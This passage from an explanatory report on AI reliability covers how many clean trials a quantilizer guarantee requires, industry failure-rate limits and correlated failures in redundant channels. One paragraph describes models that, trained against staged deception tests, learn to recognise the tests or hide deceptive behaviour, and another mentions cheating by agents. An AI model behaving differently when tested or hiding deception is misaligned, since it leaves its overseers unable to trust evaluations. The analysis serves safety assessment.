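Establishing safety through the demonstrators therefore takes a lot of data. Suppose the owner of a quantilizer with q = 0.01 wants at most one disaster in a million runs. The guarantee then requires that people cause at most one in 100 million runs, and showing that would take 300 million recorded human runs without a disaster. Testing the finished quantilizer directly would take only 3 million. The guarantee is useful before anyone has built the system, or when a failed test would itself be the disaster, but the data it requires grow in proportion to 1/q.

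Clean trials count only if they are independent and resemble the system's real work. A million runs spread over 100 scenarios test the system thoroughly in those scenarios, but they sample only 100 of the scenarios it could face. If all the runs are clean, as many as 3 per cent of other scenarios could still cause a failure. Tests on agents working alone would also have missed most of the cheating by Vaid's agents. Trials of one version of a model do not count for the next unless its developers can show that the change does not matter.

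Some failures do not show up in ordinary use. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, contrasts evident failures, such as a flat tyre, with hidden ones, such as a flat spare that the driver discovers only when it is needed. Developers can catch some deceptive behaviour by giving a model a staged opportunity to deceive them. If they then train the model to pass such tests, they may teach it to recognise the tests or hide the behaviour, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. The 3/n rule does not apply to a system that behaves differently when it is being tested.

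### The failure rates engineers accept

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists the failure rates that various industries tolerate. For aircraft, the US guidance circular AC 25.1309-1 sets the limit for catastrophic failures, which normally destroy the aircraft and kill multiple people, at less than one per billion flight hours. The table compares this with other limits from the same list and with NASA's limit on the risk of killing the crew, which comes from the MIRI essay. The last column applies the 3/n rule.

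| Failure | Limit | Clean record needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic aircraft failure | 1 in a billion per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours |
| Hardware failure of all of a car's wheel brakes | 1 in 100 million per hour | 300 million hours |
| Industrial safety system in continuous use, strictest level of IEC 61508 | 1 in 100 million per hour | 300 million hours |
| Industrial safety system needed at most once a year, strictest level | 1 in 10,000 per demand | 30,000 demands |
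| Damage to a US reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per year | 30,000 reactor-years |
| Loss of a NASA crew | 1 in 270 per mission | 810 missions |

According to the MIRI essay, the largest single risk that the oil and gas industry routinely accepts is very roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death, which is similar to an average American's risk of dying in a car crash. The industry sets much stricter safety standards for anything that could poison a nearby city.

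These limits apply to dangerous failures, so they should be compared with the rate of human accidents, not human errors. The fuel depot had one fire in 10 million valve openings. At ten openings an hour, that is one fire in a million hours, which is 1,000 times the aircraft limit and would only just meet the second-lowest of the four levels in IEC 61508. If a quantilizer with q = 0.01 made fires 100 times as likely, the depot would have one fire in 10,000 hours and miss even the lowest level, which is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

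No manufacturer can fly a new aircraft for 3 billion hours before selling it, but engineers can combine parts that are practical to test. If three control channels each fail in one hour out of 1,000, and the failures are independent, all three will fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. About 3,000 hours without a failure are enough to test each channel to the one-in-1,000 level.

The calculation assumes that the channels fail independently, which is much harder to test than the reliability of each channel. If 1 per cent of the failures are shared, all three channels will fail together about once in 100,000 hours, 10,000 times as often as if their failures were independent. A clean 3,000-hour test would almost certainly not reveal this. If the three channels are copies of one model, most of their failures may be shared, which would make three channels little safer than one.
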